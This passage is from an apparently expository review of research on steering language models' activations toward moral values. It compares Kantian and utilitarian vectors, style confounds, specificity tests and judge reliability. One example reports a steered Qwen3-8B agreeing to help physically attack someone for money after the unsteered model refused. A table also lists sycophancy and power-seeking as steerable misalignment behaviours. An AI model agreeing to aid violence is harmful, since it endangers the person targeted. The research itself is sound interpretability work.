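Adarsh and colleagues had an LLM judge compare 288 pairs of steered and unsteered answers and name the differences. One person reduced its 1,028 suggestions to 26 features. The judge then scored each feature in each answer as absent (0), moderate (1) or strong (2), and a person scored 120 of the pairs for comparison. The researchers kept the 15 features for which the person and the judge agreed well enough on the direction of change. Agreement was only moderate for most of them, averaging 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hedging and ethical stance were among the features they dropped, so the results can't show whether steering made the models more likely to call something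 morally wrong.

Steering produced a significant change in 424 of 495 tests, one for each combination of three models, eleven behaviours and fifteen features. Ambiguity rose in 94% of its tests, contradiction in 91%, metaphor in 76% and repetition in 61%. Formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%, while the use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. Emotional tone and evaluative language (calling things good or bad) rose for some combinations of model and behaviour and fell for others. Reasoning depth increased in Qwen but decreased in Llama and Gemma.

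Statistical significance is weak evidence of a large effect here, because each test covers hundreds of questions at eight steering strengths. Adarsh and colleagues also report how consistently the changed answers moved in one direction, on a scale where 1 means they all did. The averages were about 0.80 for ambiguity, 0.75 for contradiction and 0.37 for metaphor. But in the sample that a person checked, fewer than 15% of the pairs showed any trace of each feature, so the typical steered answer was neither contradictory nor metaphorical.

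Some of the change in style may come from disturbing the model, whatever the vector contains, because a style hidden in the vectors doesn't explain the evidence very well. The rise in metaphor was about the same at every strength, and half of the strengths were negative. If the vector contained a metaphorical style, adding it might increase metaphor, but subtracting it shouldn't. Adarsh and colleagues also built vectors for the features themselves and found that, at the middle layers where they steered, these had an average cosine near zero with the behaviour vectors, though positive and negative values could have cancelled across features.

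One of their examples looks like such a disturbance. A user offers Qwen3-8B money for help kicking a friend's ex-boyfriend. Without steering, the model refuses. With steering, it agrees to help, then adds that this response is unethical and warns of criminal charges. The judge recorded an increase in technical vocabulary. More importantly, steering changed the model's decision, but its moral commentary still supported refusing.

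In another example, Qwen3-8B rejects the claim that only total happiness matters, both with and without steering. The unsteered answer mentions Bentham and Mill, along with critics' concern that the view could justify questionable actions. The steered answer leaves out the philosophers and appeals to fairness, justice and the distribution of well-being. The judge recorded this as a loss of evidence, but the objection to the claim also changed, so a feature scored as style can include part of the reasoning.

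### Undoing the change in style

If steering worked only through style, restoring the original style should also restore the original answer. Adarsh and colleagues tried this for six features: formality, reasoning depth, terminology, contextualisation, evaluative language and repetition. For each one they built a second vector d from the difference between answers where the feature was strong and answers where it was absent. They then steered with both vectors at once:

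h + αv + sβd

Here v is the behaviour vector, s is +1 to bring a feature back or −1 to remove it, and β is proportional to the size of α. Adding d at a different layer, or removing the part of d that lies along v, worked about as well as the original version.

The researchers applied the correction only to answers in which steering had moved a feature from one extreme to the other. It returned the feature to its original score in 78% of cases. Evaluative language was the easiest to correct, at 93%, and repetition the hardest, at 48%. Removing reasoning depth worked in 96% of cases and adding it back in 63%, so it seems easier to remove a chain of reasons than to create one.

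After successful corrections, the model still preferred the same answer option as under ordinary steering in 92.8% of cases. This figure is inflated because it includes cases where steering hadn't reversed the model's preference, so the correction had nothing to undo. A better measure is how strongly the preference responds to α, and the correction left 86% to 89% of that response intact. Most of steering's effect on the choice therefore doesn't depend on the corrected feature.

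That is good evidence that steering changes more than style. It is weaker evidence that steering changes the value, because the researchers measured a preference between two answer options, which a vector could produce by favouring "Yes". They also corrected only one feature at a time, so the other fourteen could still have contributed. When they restored formality in Qwen, the preference remained in only 61% of cases, which suggests that tone and choice are sometimes hard to separate.

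### Why the layer matters

How much a steering vector can change besides wording depends partly on the layer where researchers add it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* by training one vector at a time, each at a different layer, to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. They trained each vector with reinforcement learning, based on whether the model's final answers were correct.

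In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the steering vector at the last layer raised average accuracy from about 14% to 29%. No later layer processes this vector, so its only direct effect is to change how likely each possible next token is. Sinii and colleagues found that it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of the prompt instead of using the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

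The vector at the next-to-last layer improved accuracy further and worked differently. The researchers tested the parts of the one remaining layer by letting the vector reach some and bypass others. Most of the effect went through the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token's state separately. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the ones before it, stayed largely the same. The vector promoted symbols that start a new line or a code comment, and favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector had a weaker effect, mainly favouring the opening word "Step". No single component explained the effect of that model's next-to-last-layer vector.

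A value vector added at the last layer would be a bias on vocabulary almost by definition. At a middle layer, the model still has many layers in which to combine the vector with the facts of the case, which it would need to do to apply a value. Abootorabi and colleagues and Xu and Sun both steered at middle layers in their main experiments. Steering there could change the model's reasoning, but the later layers may still convert the vector into little more than a preference for certain words. Adarsh and colleagues found that behaviour vectors and style vectors become more entangled towards the later layers, which is another reason to doubt steering at late layers.

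Sinii and colleagues optimised their vectors for correct answers, not for values, and a vector averaged from value examples may work differently. Still, in their experiment, changing the first word of the model's answer was enough for it to solve many more problems, because the first word affects the rest of the answer. A value vector that made an answer open with "Yes" could similarly change the argument that follows, even if it directly changed only that word.

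### Linked styles and uneven traits

Changing one aspect of style often changes others, even without steering vectors. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, prompted three models to adopt one of twelve styles, and a judge compared each response with a neutral one. The judge found responses to the conciseness prompt more expert than neutral ones only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It found responses to the impartiality prompt more empathetic than neutral ones 40.1% of the time, and responses to the empathy prompt more impartial 57.6% of the time.

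Cho and colleagues used steering to repair such side effects. They prompted Llama 3 to be concise and added a vector for expertise. The rate for expertise rose from 28% to 66%, but the rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 37%. Asking for both styles in the prompt instead lowered conciseness less, to 48%. Some loss of conciseness is unavoidable, since expert answers need room for explanation. But longer responses also tended to win on friendliness and empathy, so a value-steering vector that only lengthened the text might make it seem kinder.

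*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the target behaviour.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
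| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Sycophancy and power-seeking were among the behaviours where steering most outperformed prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but can't supply the knowledge that makes up a particular person. For example, they say a Marie Curie vector changes the style of the text without providing the substance of her identity.

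Values fall somewhere between these cases. Benevolence resembles a disposition, so these results suggest it should steer well. Kantian duty is partly a body of ideas, and a model that picked up its stern tone but not its test for rules would fail in the same way as the Marie Curie case. Sycophancy, however, is evidence against a purely stylistic account, because a sycophantic model changes what it agrees with as well as how it sounds.

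The trait scores should be read with some caution. Across all trials, steering reduced average relevance to 44.0 and average coherence to 49.3, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. A response could therefore score highly for a trait even if it strayed from the question. Bas and Novak acknowledge that their judge may reward caricature, and they steered only one layer of one model.

Style isn't always easy to steer either. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), bullet points and formal or informal tone were among the traits that steered best in two models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the worst. The traits that steered best resembled how language models already write. If the same holds for values, steering should work best for the kind of moral prose that a model already writes readily.

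### When a change of wording is also a change of value

A defender of value steering can accept nearly all of this. People express values partly through the words they choose, and someone who came to care more about strangers would probably start to describe their suffering in stronger terms. We should expect wording to change when a value changes, so a change in wording can't show that only the wording changed. No one could write a compassionate story and a cruel one with the same vocabulary, so any contrast for compassion will include differences in wording.

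*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to a matched contrast. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, a language model wrote a shared setup and then two stories from it, keeping everything but the concept as similar as it could. Vectors built without any stories from a given genre still separated the two kinds of story in that genre almost perfectly. Diaries and news reports differ greatly in tone, so these vectors can't depend on the tone of a single genre, though words typical of a concept could appear in every genre.

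In one example, Qwen3-8B writes without steering that homework can be beneficial, depending on the child. Steered towards hate, it writes that homework is harmful and does not help children. The tone is harsher, but the claim about homework also changes. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), steering changed how much money a model gave away, a result that depends even less on wording. The model played the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism. But strong steering away from altruism also increased the gift, so the amount isn't a reliable measure of how altruistic the model has become.

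A researcher could distinguish a change of wording from a change of value by varying the facts of a case and checking which ones affect the model's verdict. Suppose the researcher is testing a steering vector for strict Kantian duty. In one pair of cases, a lie brings either a small benefit or a large one. In a second pair, the benefit stays the same, but one case requires a lie and the other only a refusal to answer. If the model applies the Kantian standard, its verdict should depend on whether the case requires a lie, not on the size of the benefit. If steering has changed only the wording, the size of the benefit should affect the verdict as much as it did before steering, however often the model mentions duty.

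The model should output only its verdict, with the order of the options varied, so that neither its tone nor a bias toward one label can affect the result. The researcher should also build a comparison vector from answers that sound Kantian but base their verdicts on consequences, like Answer A in the case of the friend in hiding. If that vector changed the verdicts in the same way, the Kantian sound would be enough to explain the effect. Wording and tone could not explain the change if only the original vector made the verdicts depend on the lie and not on the benefit, and if it still did so after a correction like Adarsh and colleagues' had restored the usual style.

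## The case that steering adds moral talk in general, not the named value

A vector built for utilitarianism might increase Kantian reasoning in a model's answers as much as a vector built for Kantian duty does. Both vectors would then have a category effect, meaning that they add moral content in general rather than their own theory, and a researcher who tested only the Kantian vector could mistake this for a specifically Kantian effect. The steering could change more than wording, because the model might also reason more seriously about the case.

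Researchers usually compare steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered by a random vector. A vector that promotes every kind of moral reasoning would pass both checks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows, in an experiment outside ethics, that a random vector can be a misleading baseline. In a Qwen model, the target task's vector had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector, but three other structured vectors of the same length had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. In a Llama model, the target task's vector had an effect of 0.82 and no other vector exceeded 0.09, so the problem depends on the model.

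### Comparing a vector with its rival

Xu and Sun use a stricter control, which they call the competing-target test. They compare the Kantian vector with a utilitarian vector built in exactly the same way. Anything the two constructions share should affect both results equally, so subtracting one result from the other should remove it.

They built the vectors from 64 dilemmas in two public collections, one of expert-written cases and one of choices between two actions. They computed the vectors from the differences in activations between the neutral request and the request for a theory, using three methods: the average difference, the main direction along which the differences lie, and the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two requests apart. They also varied the source of the dilemmas, the sample, and whether the request came before or after the dilemma, which gave 24 Kantian vectors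 and 24 matching utilitarian ones for each model.

Xu and Sun then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B at layer 20, with strengths of 1.5 and 3 in both directions. They tested the steered models on eight dilemmas that they had not used to build the vectors or choose the settings. They generated each answer by taking the most likely token at every step, so a given prompt and vector always produced the same answer.

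The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer for both theories on the scale from 0 to 1. Two quantities follow from these scores:

selectivity = (rise in the target's score) − (rise in the competing theory's score)

specificity = (target's score under its own vector) − (target's score under the competing vector)

An invented example shows what they measure.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
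|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| Kantian vector | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Utilitarian vector | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Kantian instruction | 6/6 | 1/6 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian and utilitarian scores by 1/6 each, so its selectivity is 0. Researchers who looked only at the Kantian score would miss this and call the vector a success. The utilitarian vector produces the same Kantian score as the Kantian vector, so the specificity is also 0 (3/6 − 3/6). The instruction raises the Kantian score by 4/6 and lowers the utilitarian score by 1/6, which gives a selectivity of 5/6.

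Xu and Sun report specificity as an average over the two theories because one vector may be stronger than the other. If the Kantian vector in the example had lifted both scores to 4/6, the specificity for Kant would have been 1/6, even though the text would still have scored no higher on Kant than on utilitarianism. The specificity for utilitarianism would have been −1/6, so the average would still have been 0.

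A small experiment can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that two vectors are equivalent. Xu and Sun therefore decided in advance that the smallest specificity that would matter in practice was 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point on the judge's six-point rubric. They concluded that a pair of vectors fell short of this threshold only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its specificity was below 1/12 and a second statistical test agreed.

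Prompting was the positive control. If the judge couldn't tell Kantian from utilitarian reasoning, every specificity score would be near zero, whatever effect steering had. To show that the judge could tell them apart, an instruction to apply one theory had to raise that theory's score and lower the other's.

### What the test found

Prompting passed easily, with selectivity between 0.74 and 0.98 on the first eight dilemmas, depending on the model and on whether the instruction named or defined the theory. The vectors all failed, with all three recipes falling below the margin at both positive strengths in every model. The highest upper bound on their selectivity was 0.05.

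Xu and Sun then repeated the test on 24 more dilemmas, using the average-difference vectors at a strength of 3. The table combines the results for all 32.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of an instruction defining the theory | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Specificity of the vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper 95% bound on specificity | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Paired answers identical word for word | 5% | 8% | 33% |

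The identical answers are striking because they don't depend on a judge. At a strength of 1.5 on the first eight dilemmas, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in about a fifth of pairs in Llama and OLMo. Nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed it in exactly the same way. In Qwen, 59% of pairs matched, but in most of those neither vector had changed the answer. Identical answers can't settle the matter alone, because the vectors' effects could still depend heavily on the named value in the four fifths of Llama and OLMo pairs that differed.

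In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either talk to the student and follow school policy, or falsify evidence. Unsteered OLMo chooses the first option, with the explanation that falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. When instructed to be Kantian, it gives the same decision, but the explanation is now based on whether everyone could will the falsification as a universal rule, and the scores become 1 for Kant and 0 for utilitarianism. With either steering vector, it repeats the unsteered explanation almost word for word, with small changes near the end about a just process or the school's reputation.

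The unsteered answer in this example already scored 5/6 for both theories, although most people would say something similar about cheating. So the judge seems to score ordinary talk of honesty and harm highly. With both scores starting that high, neither could rise much, but a selective vector could still have lowered the rival theory's score, as the instruction did.

A more serious weakness of the main experiment is that the vectors barely affected the answers, so they would look interchangeable whatever they contained. Xu and Sun had set a separate rule that a useful vector must, among other things, raise its own target's score by at least 1/12 without damaging the text. Three settings met the rule on the dilemmas used for tuning, but none met it on the held-out ones. In 14 of the 15 cases where they compared the size of the effect at the two strengths, the two scores changed by less than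 1/12 in total.

The tests at higher strengths matter more for that reason. Xu and Sun applied the average differences at their full original length, well above the highest strength in the main experiment. Specificity was 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in OLMo and Qwen, but only the Llama result was precise enough to rule out a value above the margin. At twice the original length, specificity was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. The OLMo pair exceeded the margin, but only because both vectors lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian one lowered it further. Text quality also fell by more than Xu and Sun's rule allows. Even that pair had only about a sixth of prompting's selectivity, so steered text may reflect the named theory slightly at these strengths, but far less than instructed text does.

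The choice of layer doesn't explain the failure either. Only one of 24 combinations of model, layer and strength reached the margin, with a specificity of 0.09 at layer 26 in Llama. The Kantian vector alone produced this result, mostly by lowering the utilitarian score, and neighboring layers showed nothing similar.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 720 answers from each model, and its scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34 for Kantian reasoning and 0.43 to 0.68 for utilitarian reasoning. Both judges still separated the two instructions, and for every pair of vectors that both judges scored, both results fell below the margin. No people rated the answers. We can therefore be fairly confident that the judges recognise the explicit Kantian reasoning that an instruction produces, but less confident that they would notice a subtler argument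 like Answer B, which applies the Kantian standard without naming it.

### What the two vectors share

The activations suggest why the vectors behave alike. Any two vectors can be split into a part they share and a part on which they differ. For the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U,

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. As an invented example, take v_K = (3, 1) and v_U = (3, −1). Then s = (3, 0) and d = (0, 1). The squared length of each vector is 10, and d accounts for 1 of that, or 10%.

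In the three models, d accounted for only 5% to 8% of the squared length. The average cosine between matching Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.85 to 0.90, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Xu and Sun derive how much this should weaken the specificity. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of c, and if a score changes in proportion to the strength of a small push, then

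average specificity ≈ √((1 − c)/2) × (selectivity of an equally strong push along d)

With c = 0.90, the square root is 0.22, so steering with the full vector should be less than a quarter as selective as steering at the same strength with d alone.

To find out what s represents, Xu and Sun recorded activations under several other instructions. In one, they asked the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework. In another, they added a paragraph with no moral content, about as long as the definitions of the theories. In every model, s was closer to the direction for the unnamed framework than to the direction for the filler paragraph, so s isn't just the effect of a longer prompt. Three further theories, including Aristotle's virtue ethics, shared the same large component. At every layer, the squared length of the shared part was at least six times that of the theory-specific part.

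Xu and Sun conclude that s is a request to apply some framework. It may not be specific to ethics. When they asked the model to take an economic or a legal perspective, the component shared by those two instructions had a cosine of about 0.7 with s. A model steered with s may therefore be responding as if asked to argue from a stated point of view, and "moral talk in general" may be too narrow a name for what these vectors carry.

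The vector s also does not simply add moral reasoning of every kind. Applied alone, it moved the answers towards Kant in all three models, by a seventh to a third of prompting's selectivity. A random vector of the same length also moved them towards Kant, by about a tenth, because disturbing the model lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The effect of s was clearly larger than the random vector's only in OLMo. The two judges also disagreed, for OLMo and Qwen, on whether steering in the main experiment had raised or lowered the utilitarian score. The evidence that the two vectors do the same thing is therefore considerably better than the evidence that they make the model more moral in its reasoning.

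The model seems able to distinguish the theories despite the small d, since it applies them very well when instructed to. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) also found distinct activation patterns for five ethical frameworks in six models, although its probes partly relied on surface features of the test questions. The more likely problem is that each vector comes from a contrast with a neutral request, which leaves most of it shared with the other vectors.

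Steering vectors outside ethics can also consist mostly of a shared component. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied vectors for different kinds of failure in medical language models. Only about 12% of the variation in one such vector was specific to its kind of failure, and steering didn't correct that failure in any of 29 configurations. A vector for refusal was more than 99% specific and did steer the model. The size of the shared component evidently depends on the property and the contrast, so researchers need to measure it for each new vector.

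### Why one edit falls short of an instruction

Xu and Sun steered along d alone to test whether dropping the shared part would fix the problem. This contrasts the two theories directly, as *Where Paths Split* (2026) does to move models between utilitarian and deontological reasoning. At its original length, d recovered only about a tenth of prompting's selectivity. A random vector as long as the full framework vectors did equally well, so the result is not evidence of control.

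Xu and Sun computed the difference between the two theories separately for each held-out dilemma, using the model's own activations under the two instructions. Adding this tailored difference worked no better than adding the average over many dilemmas. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the average fits no particular dilemma well.

They then ran the model with the neutral instruction but replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. When they did this at every layer, the model's predictions for the next token exactly matched those of the instructed model, but the answer that followed still recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity. Of 16 pairs of answers, 9 were identical for the two theories in Llama, 1 in OLMo and 6 in Qwen.

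This result is informative because each new token a transformer generates can draw on the activations at every earlier position, including those of the instruction. An instructed model can therefore use the definition of Kantian duty at every step of its answer. The model with overwritten activations gets only a summary at one position, and it soon continues as it would have without any mention of Kant. Xu and Sun had decided beforehand that a recovery of a tenth or less would point to the position of the edit, not the layer, as the cause.

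Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token the model writes. A constant vector can probably get a model to argue from principles more easily than it can get the model to work out what a particular principle requires in a particular case. If so, value faithfulness would be harder to steer than a general style of reasoning, though Xu and Sun did not test this.

Steering more strongly along d improves selectivity. At higher multiples of its original length, d recovered between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity while the text stayed within the quality limits. A random vector of comparable length recovered at most an eighth. At eight times the original length, d recovered just under half in Llama and Qwen, but the text no longer met the quality limits, and in OLMo every answer ran to the length limit.

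This is the best evidence in the study that adding a vector can steer a model towards one theory and away from another, but it is also the result that the second judge's scores supported least. In Llama and OLMo, the second judge's scores for about a third of the single edits fell outside the first judge's margin of error. These included edits in the positive direction along d, for which the second judge scored recovery at zero or below.

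Xu and Sun also tested whether the method could separate any pair of targets at all. They built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, again by contrasting each instruction with the neutral one. The cosine between the two tone vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5, so they shared much less. At twice its original length, each vector moved the answers towards its own tone, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28. The second judge's figures were similar, at 0.18 to 0.27.

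The success with tone shows that the test can be passed and that the method alone doesn't explain why the ethical vectors failed. With the same models, dilemmas and method, steering could select between optimism and pessimism but not between Kantian and utilitarian standards. That fits the view that steering changes the manner of an answer more easily than its reasons, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to steer values. However, optimism and pessimism are opposites, whereas Kantian ethics and utilitarianism agree about many cases, so a fairer comparison might use two tones that are as easy to confuse as those theories.

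All these results involve only two ethical theories and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Except for the overwriting test, they cover only edits that add a fixed vector. Xu and Sun acknowledge that trained or more complicated edits might separate the theories. Steering might also separate them in larger models, since Abootorabi and colleagues found that value vectors matched Schwartz's theory better as model size increased.

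### Contrasts that leave out one value

If a poor contrast causes the problem, a better one might solve it. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tried this with 21 values that organisations expect their staff to uphold, such as privacy, integrity and innovation. They used workplace scenarios, each labelled with the values it involves.

They began with the simple approach. For each scenario, a model wrote one answer that upheld all the relevant values and another that violated them all. The vector for a value is the average difference between the two answers over the scenarios that involve it. The average cosine between the vectors for different values was 0.91 to 0.94 in the three models they tested. This similarity is expected because the same pair of answers could contribute to the vectors for several values. The vectors mostly captured the difference between complying and not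 complying.

Their alternative, value-isolating activation steering (VIAS), changes one value at a time. To build the innovation vector from a scenario that also involves privacy and integrity, they prompt the model once to uphold all three values and once to uphold only privacy and integrity. They keep the two answers if an LLM judge finds that the first upholds innovation and the second doesn't, and that each upholds at least half of the other values. Both prompts include a general request to uphold values, so the effect of that request should largely cancel. In Xu and Sun's terms, the contrast is meant to remove s before the vector is computed.

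The overlap between values' vectors, measured as the average absolute cosine, fell sharply to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, but only to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini. Only 384 to 803 of roughly 2,965 candidate pairs passed the checks.

Mittal and colleagues then combined VIAS with a prompt that listed the relevant values and measured how often an answer upheld all of them.

| | Prompt alone | Prompt with VIAS |
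|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 60.5% | 72.6% |

Only the gain in Phi was statistically significant. More importantly, these figures don't show that VIAS can control one value separately from another, because Mittal and colleagues averaged the answer differences for all 21 values into a single vector and used it for every scenario. In each pair, one answer covers every listed value and the other misses a value, so the combined vector might just make the model work through the list more thoroughly.

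Their examples are consistent with that reading. In one, an employee asks how to access sensitive customer data without detection to speed up a project. Mistral refuses with the prompt alone and recommends the proper channels. With VIAS it also refuses, but adds suggestions for better systems and workflows, which the judge counts as innovation. These suggestions change the content and add a value to the answer, but they don't show that an innovation vector would have added innovation where a privacy vector would not.

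A variant of the method comes closer to testing this. For each scenario, it used only the vectors for the values involved. If each vector carried its own value, this variant should do better than a single vector used for every scenario. Without the prompt and with the same weighting, it did better in Mistral (65.9% against 63.9%) but worse in Qwen (60.2% against 61.9%) and Phi (61.6% against 62.6%). These differences are small and inconsistent, so choosing the relevant vectors brought no clear benefit.

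Mittal and colleagues also measured side effects directly, by dividing the average change in the intended value by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio above 1 means that steering raised the intended value by more than it changed the others on average. The ratios were −0.53 in Qwen, −0.14 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi, so the intended value became less common on average in Qwen and Mistral. The measure is harsh, because each value had only 16 test scenarios and every random rise or fall in another value counts as a side effect. Still, Mittal and colleagues reasonably conclude that making vectors overlap less does not by itself give independent control.

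VIAS does not include the comparison needed to answer Xu and Sun. That comparison would steer the model with the innovation vector and then with another, such as the privacy vector, and measure which raises the innovation score more. VIAS therefore shows that a careful contrast can remove most of what the vectors share, but it is still unknown whether the part that remains can make a model apply one value and not its rival.

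### How the value circle can still hold

Xu and Sun's result seems to conflict with the finding that vectors for different values are arranged roughly in the circle Schwartz's theory predicts. If each vector mostly carries the same general request, it's hard to see how twenty of them could form a circle. The explanation below is an inference, since neither study tested it.

Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all twenty vectors before measuring the angles between them, but the vectors they added to the model's activations still included it. Their contrast resembles Xu and Sun's, because it compares answers that express a value with neutral ones. The average may therefore contain a large part shared across values, which would affect the steered model's text but not the measured angles.

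The same subtraction makes the Kantian and utilitarian vectors exact opposites. Their average is s, so subtracting it leaves d and −d, which have a cosine of −1. Before the subtraction, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.85 to 0.90 and were almost interchangeable for steering.

This happens automatically with two vectors, whatever they represent, but not with twenty, so the circle is still a real finding about how the vectors differ. But it can't show whether those differences make up most of each vector or only a twentieth of it. Abootorabi and colleagues don't report the size of the average, but the first set of vectors that Mittal and colleagues built suggests it could be large. Those 21 vectors have equal length and an average cosine of 0.94 with each other, so about 94% of their squared length lies in the part they all share.

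The effects on behaviour can be read in a similar way, because Abootorabi and colleagues again removed the averages before comparing a value's neighbours with its opposites. One of their measures also depends only on the order of the effects so, as they point out, a method with tiny effects in the right order can score as well on it as one with large effects.

Suppose that steering towards benevolence raises the benevolence score by 12 points and the dominance score by 9, and that steering towards dominance does the reverse. Each vector favours its own value, as the theory predicts, but the specificity is only 3 points, because the dominance vector produces three quarters of the benevolence vector's gain in the benevolence score. Abootorabi and colleagues measured how each vector changed the score for every value, so their uncorrected results should contain the numbers needed to calculate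 specificity. They published only the corrected patterns and each method's average gain on the target value.

The studies also differ in ways that could explain part of the conflict without any large shared component. Xu and Sun tested only instruction-tuned models, in which the match with Schwartz's circle was weaker for every method. Their two theories, Kant's ethics and utilitarianism, recommend the same action in many everyday cases, whereas benevolence and dominance usually don't. Vectors for opposing values may share less, as the tone vectors did, so such a pair might pass the test that the vectors for Kant's ethics and utilitarianism failed.

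## Which measurements can tell a value from its vocabulary

Xu and Sun had little success steering towards Kantian ethics over utilitarianism, or the reverse. *Where Paths Split* reports almost complete control over a very similar pair, with a model's average utilitarian score moving from 1% to 99% as the researchers changed one setting. The studies used different models and edited the activations differently, but they also measured different things. Xu and Sun's judge read each argument to see which standard it applied, whereas the scores in *Where Paths Split* depend on which theory the model named.

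Measuring a text's vocabulary and measuring its reasoning can give opposite results. In the case of the friend in hiding, Answer A names Kant but then adds up consequences. Some of the disagreement about value steering may therefore come from the use of different measures.

### Steering between two names

*Where Paths Split* steers three small chat models, Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B, between utilitarianism and deontology, the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network of many units. The method looks for branch points, layers where the model uses the same heads for both theories but different feed-forward units.

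To find the heads, the researchers trained a probe on each head's output to predict the labels in a set of moral questions. A head counts as shared if probes on its output predict the labels for both theories well enough. To find the units, they took the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism" and kept the units whose weights align most closely with the direction the model uses to output that token.

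To steer towards utilitarianism, the method recomputes only the units specific to deontology, without input from the shared heads. This step, called gating, affects roughly 15% to 26% of the units in a layer on average.

Gating is all or nothing, so the researchers added a second stage for intermediate settings. They ran the gated models on about 14,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit and compared the activations. At each branch point they extracted a direction u, along which the activations vary as much as possible under utilitarian gating relative to deontological gating, and a direction d, for which the reverse holds. The user then chooses weights w_U and w_D for the two theories, which add up to 1. At every token, the method makes the smallest change to the state h that satisfies

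k(d − u)·h′ = log(w_D / w_U)

where h′ is the new state and k is a scaling constant. Writing a for d − u, the solution is

h′ = h + [log(w_D / w_U)/k − a·h] a / |a|²

As an invented example, let u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1) and k = 1, so that a = (−1, 1). A state of (3, 1) leans towards utilitarianism. With equal weights the logarithm is 0, and the formula adds (−1, 1) to give (2, 2), which lies equally along both directions. If the state were already (2, 2), the formula would add nothing, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the state is. The formula controls only the model's internal state, so the researchers had to measure whether a weight of 0.7 produces text that is 70% utilitarian in any sense.

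The researchers tested the models on 495 other dilemmas. The prompt asked for a verdict, morally acceptable or unacceptable, and then one sentence of explanation beginning "From a deontology perspective" or "From a utilitarianism perspective". One measure, the label rate, is the share of answers that mention utilitarian terms and no deontological ones. The researchers discarded answers that broke the format, including any that discussed both theories. Under gating, these made up 1% of Llama's answers but 11% to 15% of Yi's.

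The other measure uses the model's probabilities for the token that comes right after "From a":

utilitarian score = p(utilitarianism) / [p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)]

Each p is the probability of the word's first token. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The table shows the average scores with gating alone.

| Model | No steering | Towards utilitarianism | Towards deontology |
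|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62.5% | 83.5% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna | 80.9% | 61.0% | 15.5% |
| Yi | 58.1% | 89.1% | 15.8% |

Five of the six scores changed in the intended direction. Vicuna's score under utilitarian gating fell by 20 points when it should have risen, although the paper describes its response as milder than the other models'.

The full method did better. Llama's average score was within 5 points of the requested weight at all eleven weights tested, from 0 to 100%, and the average error was about 2 points. Vicuna's average error was about 5 points, and its largest was 14.

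A prompt that stated the weights had an average error of about 15 points on Llama, but this comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage because the prompt included an instruction to settle close cases in favour of the theory with the higher weight. At a weight of 80%, Llama's utilitarian score was 99%, which is arguably consistent with that instruction. At 0% and 100%, where the instruction was unambiguous, prompting came closer to the target than steering.

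### What a name can and cannot show

The researchers measured the probabilities of names because a probability gives a clean and continuous signal. Even a human reader, they argue, would struggle to say how utilitarian a piece of free text is. They cite an earlier study of political steering in which GPT-4o rated free answers on a seven-point scale and people checked only 21 of them. The weak agreement between Xu and Sun's two judges suggests that their worry about rating free text is justified. The score also compares the theory's name with its rival's, so a vector that made both names more likely in the same proportion would leave it unchanged. A category effect of that kind couldn't be mistaken for control.

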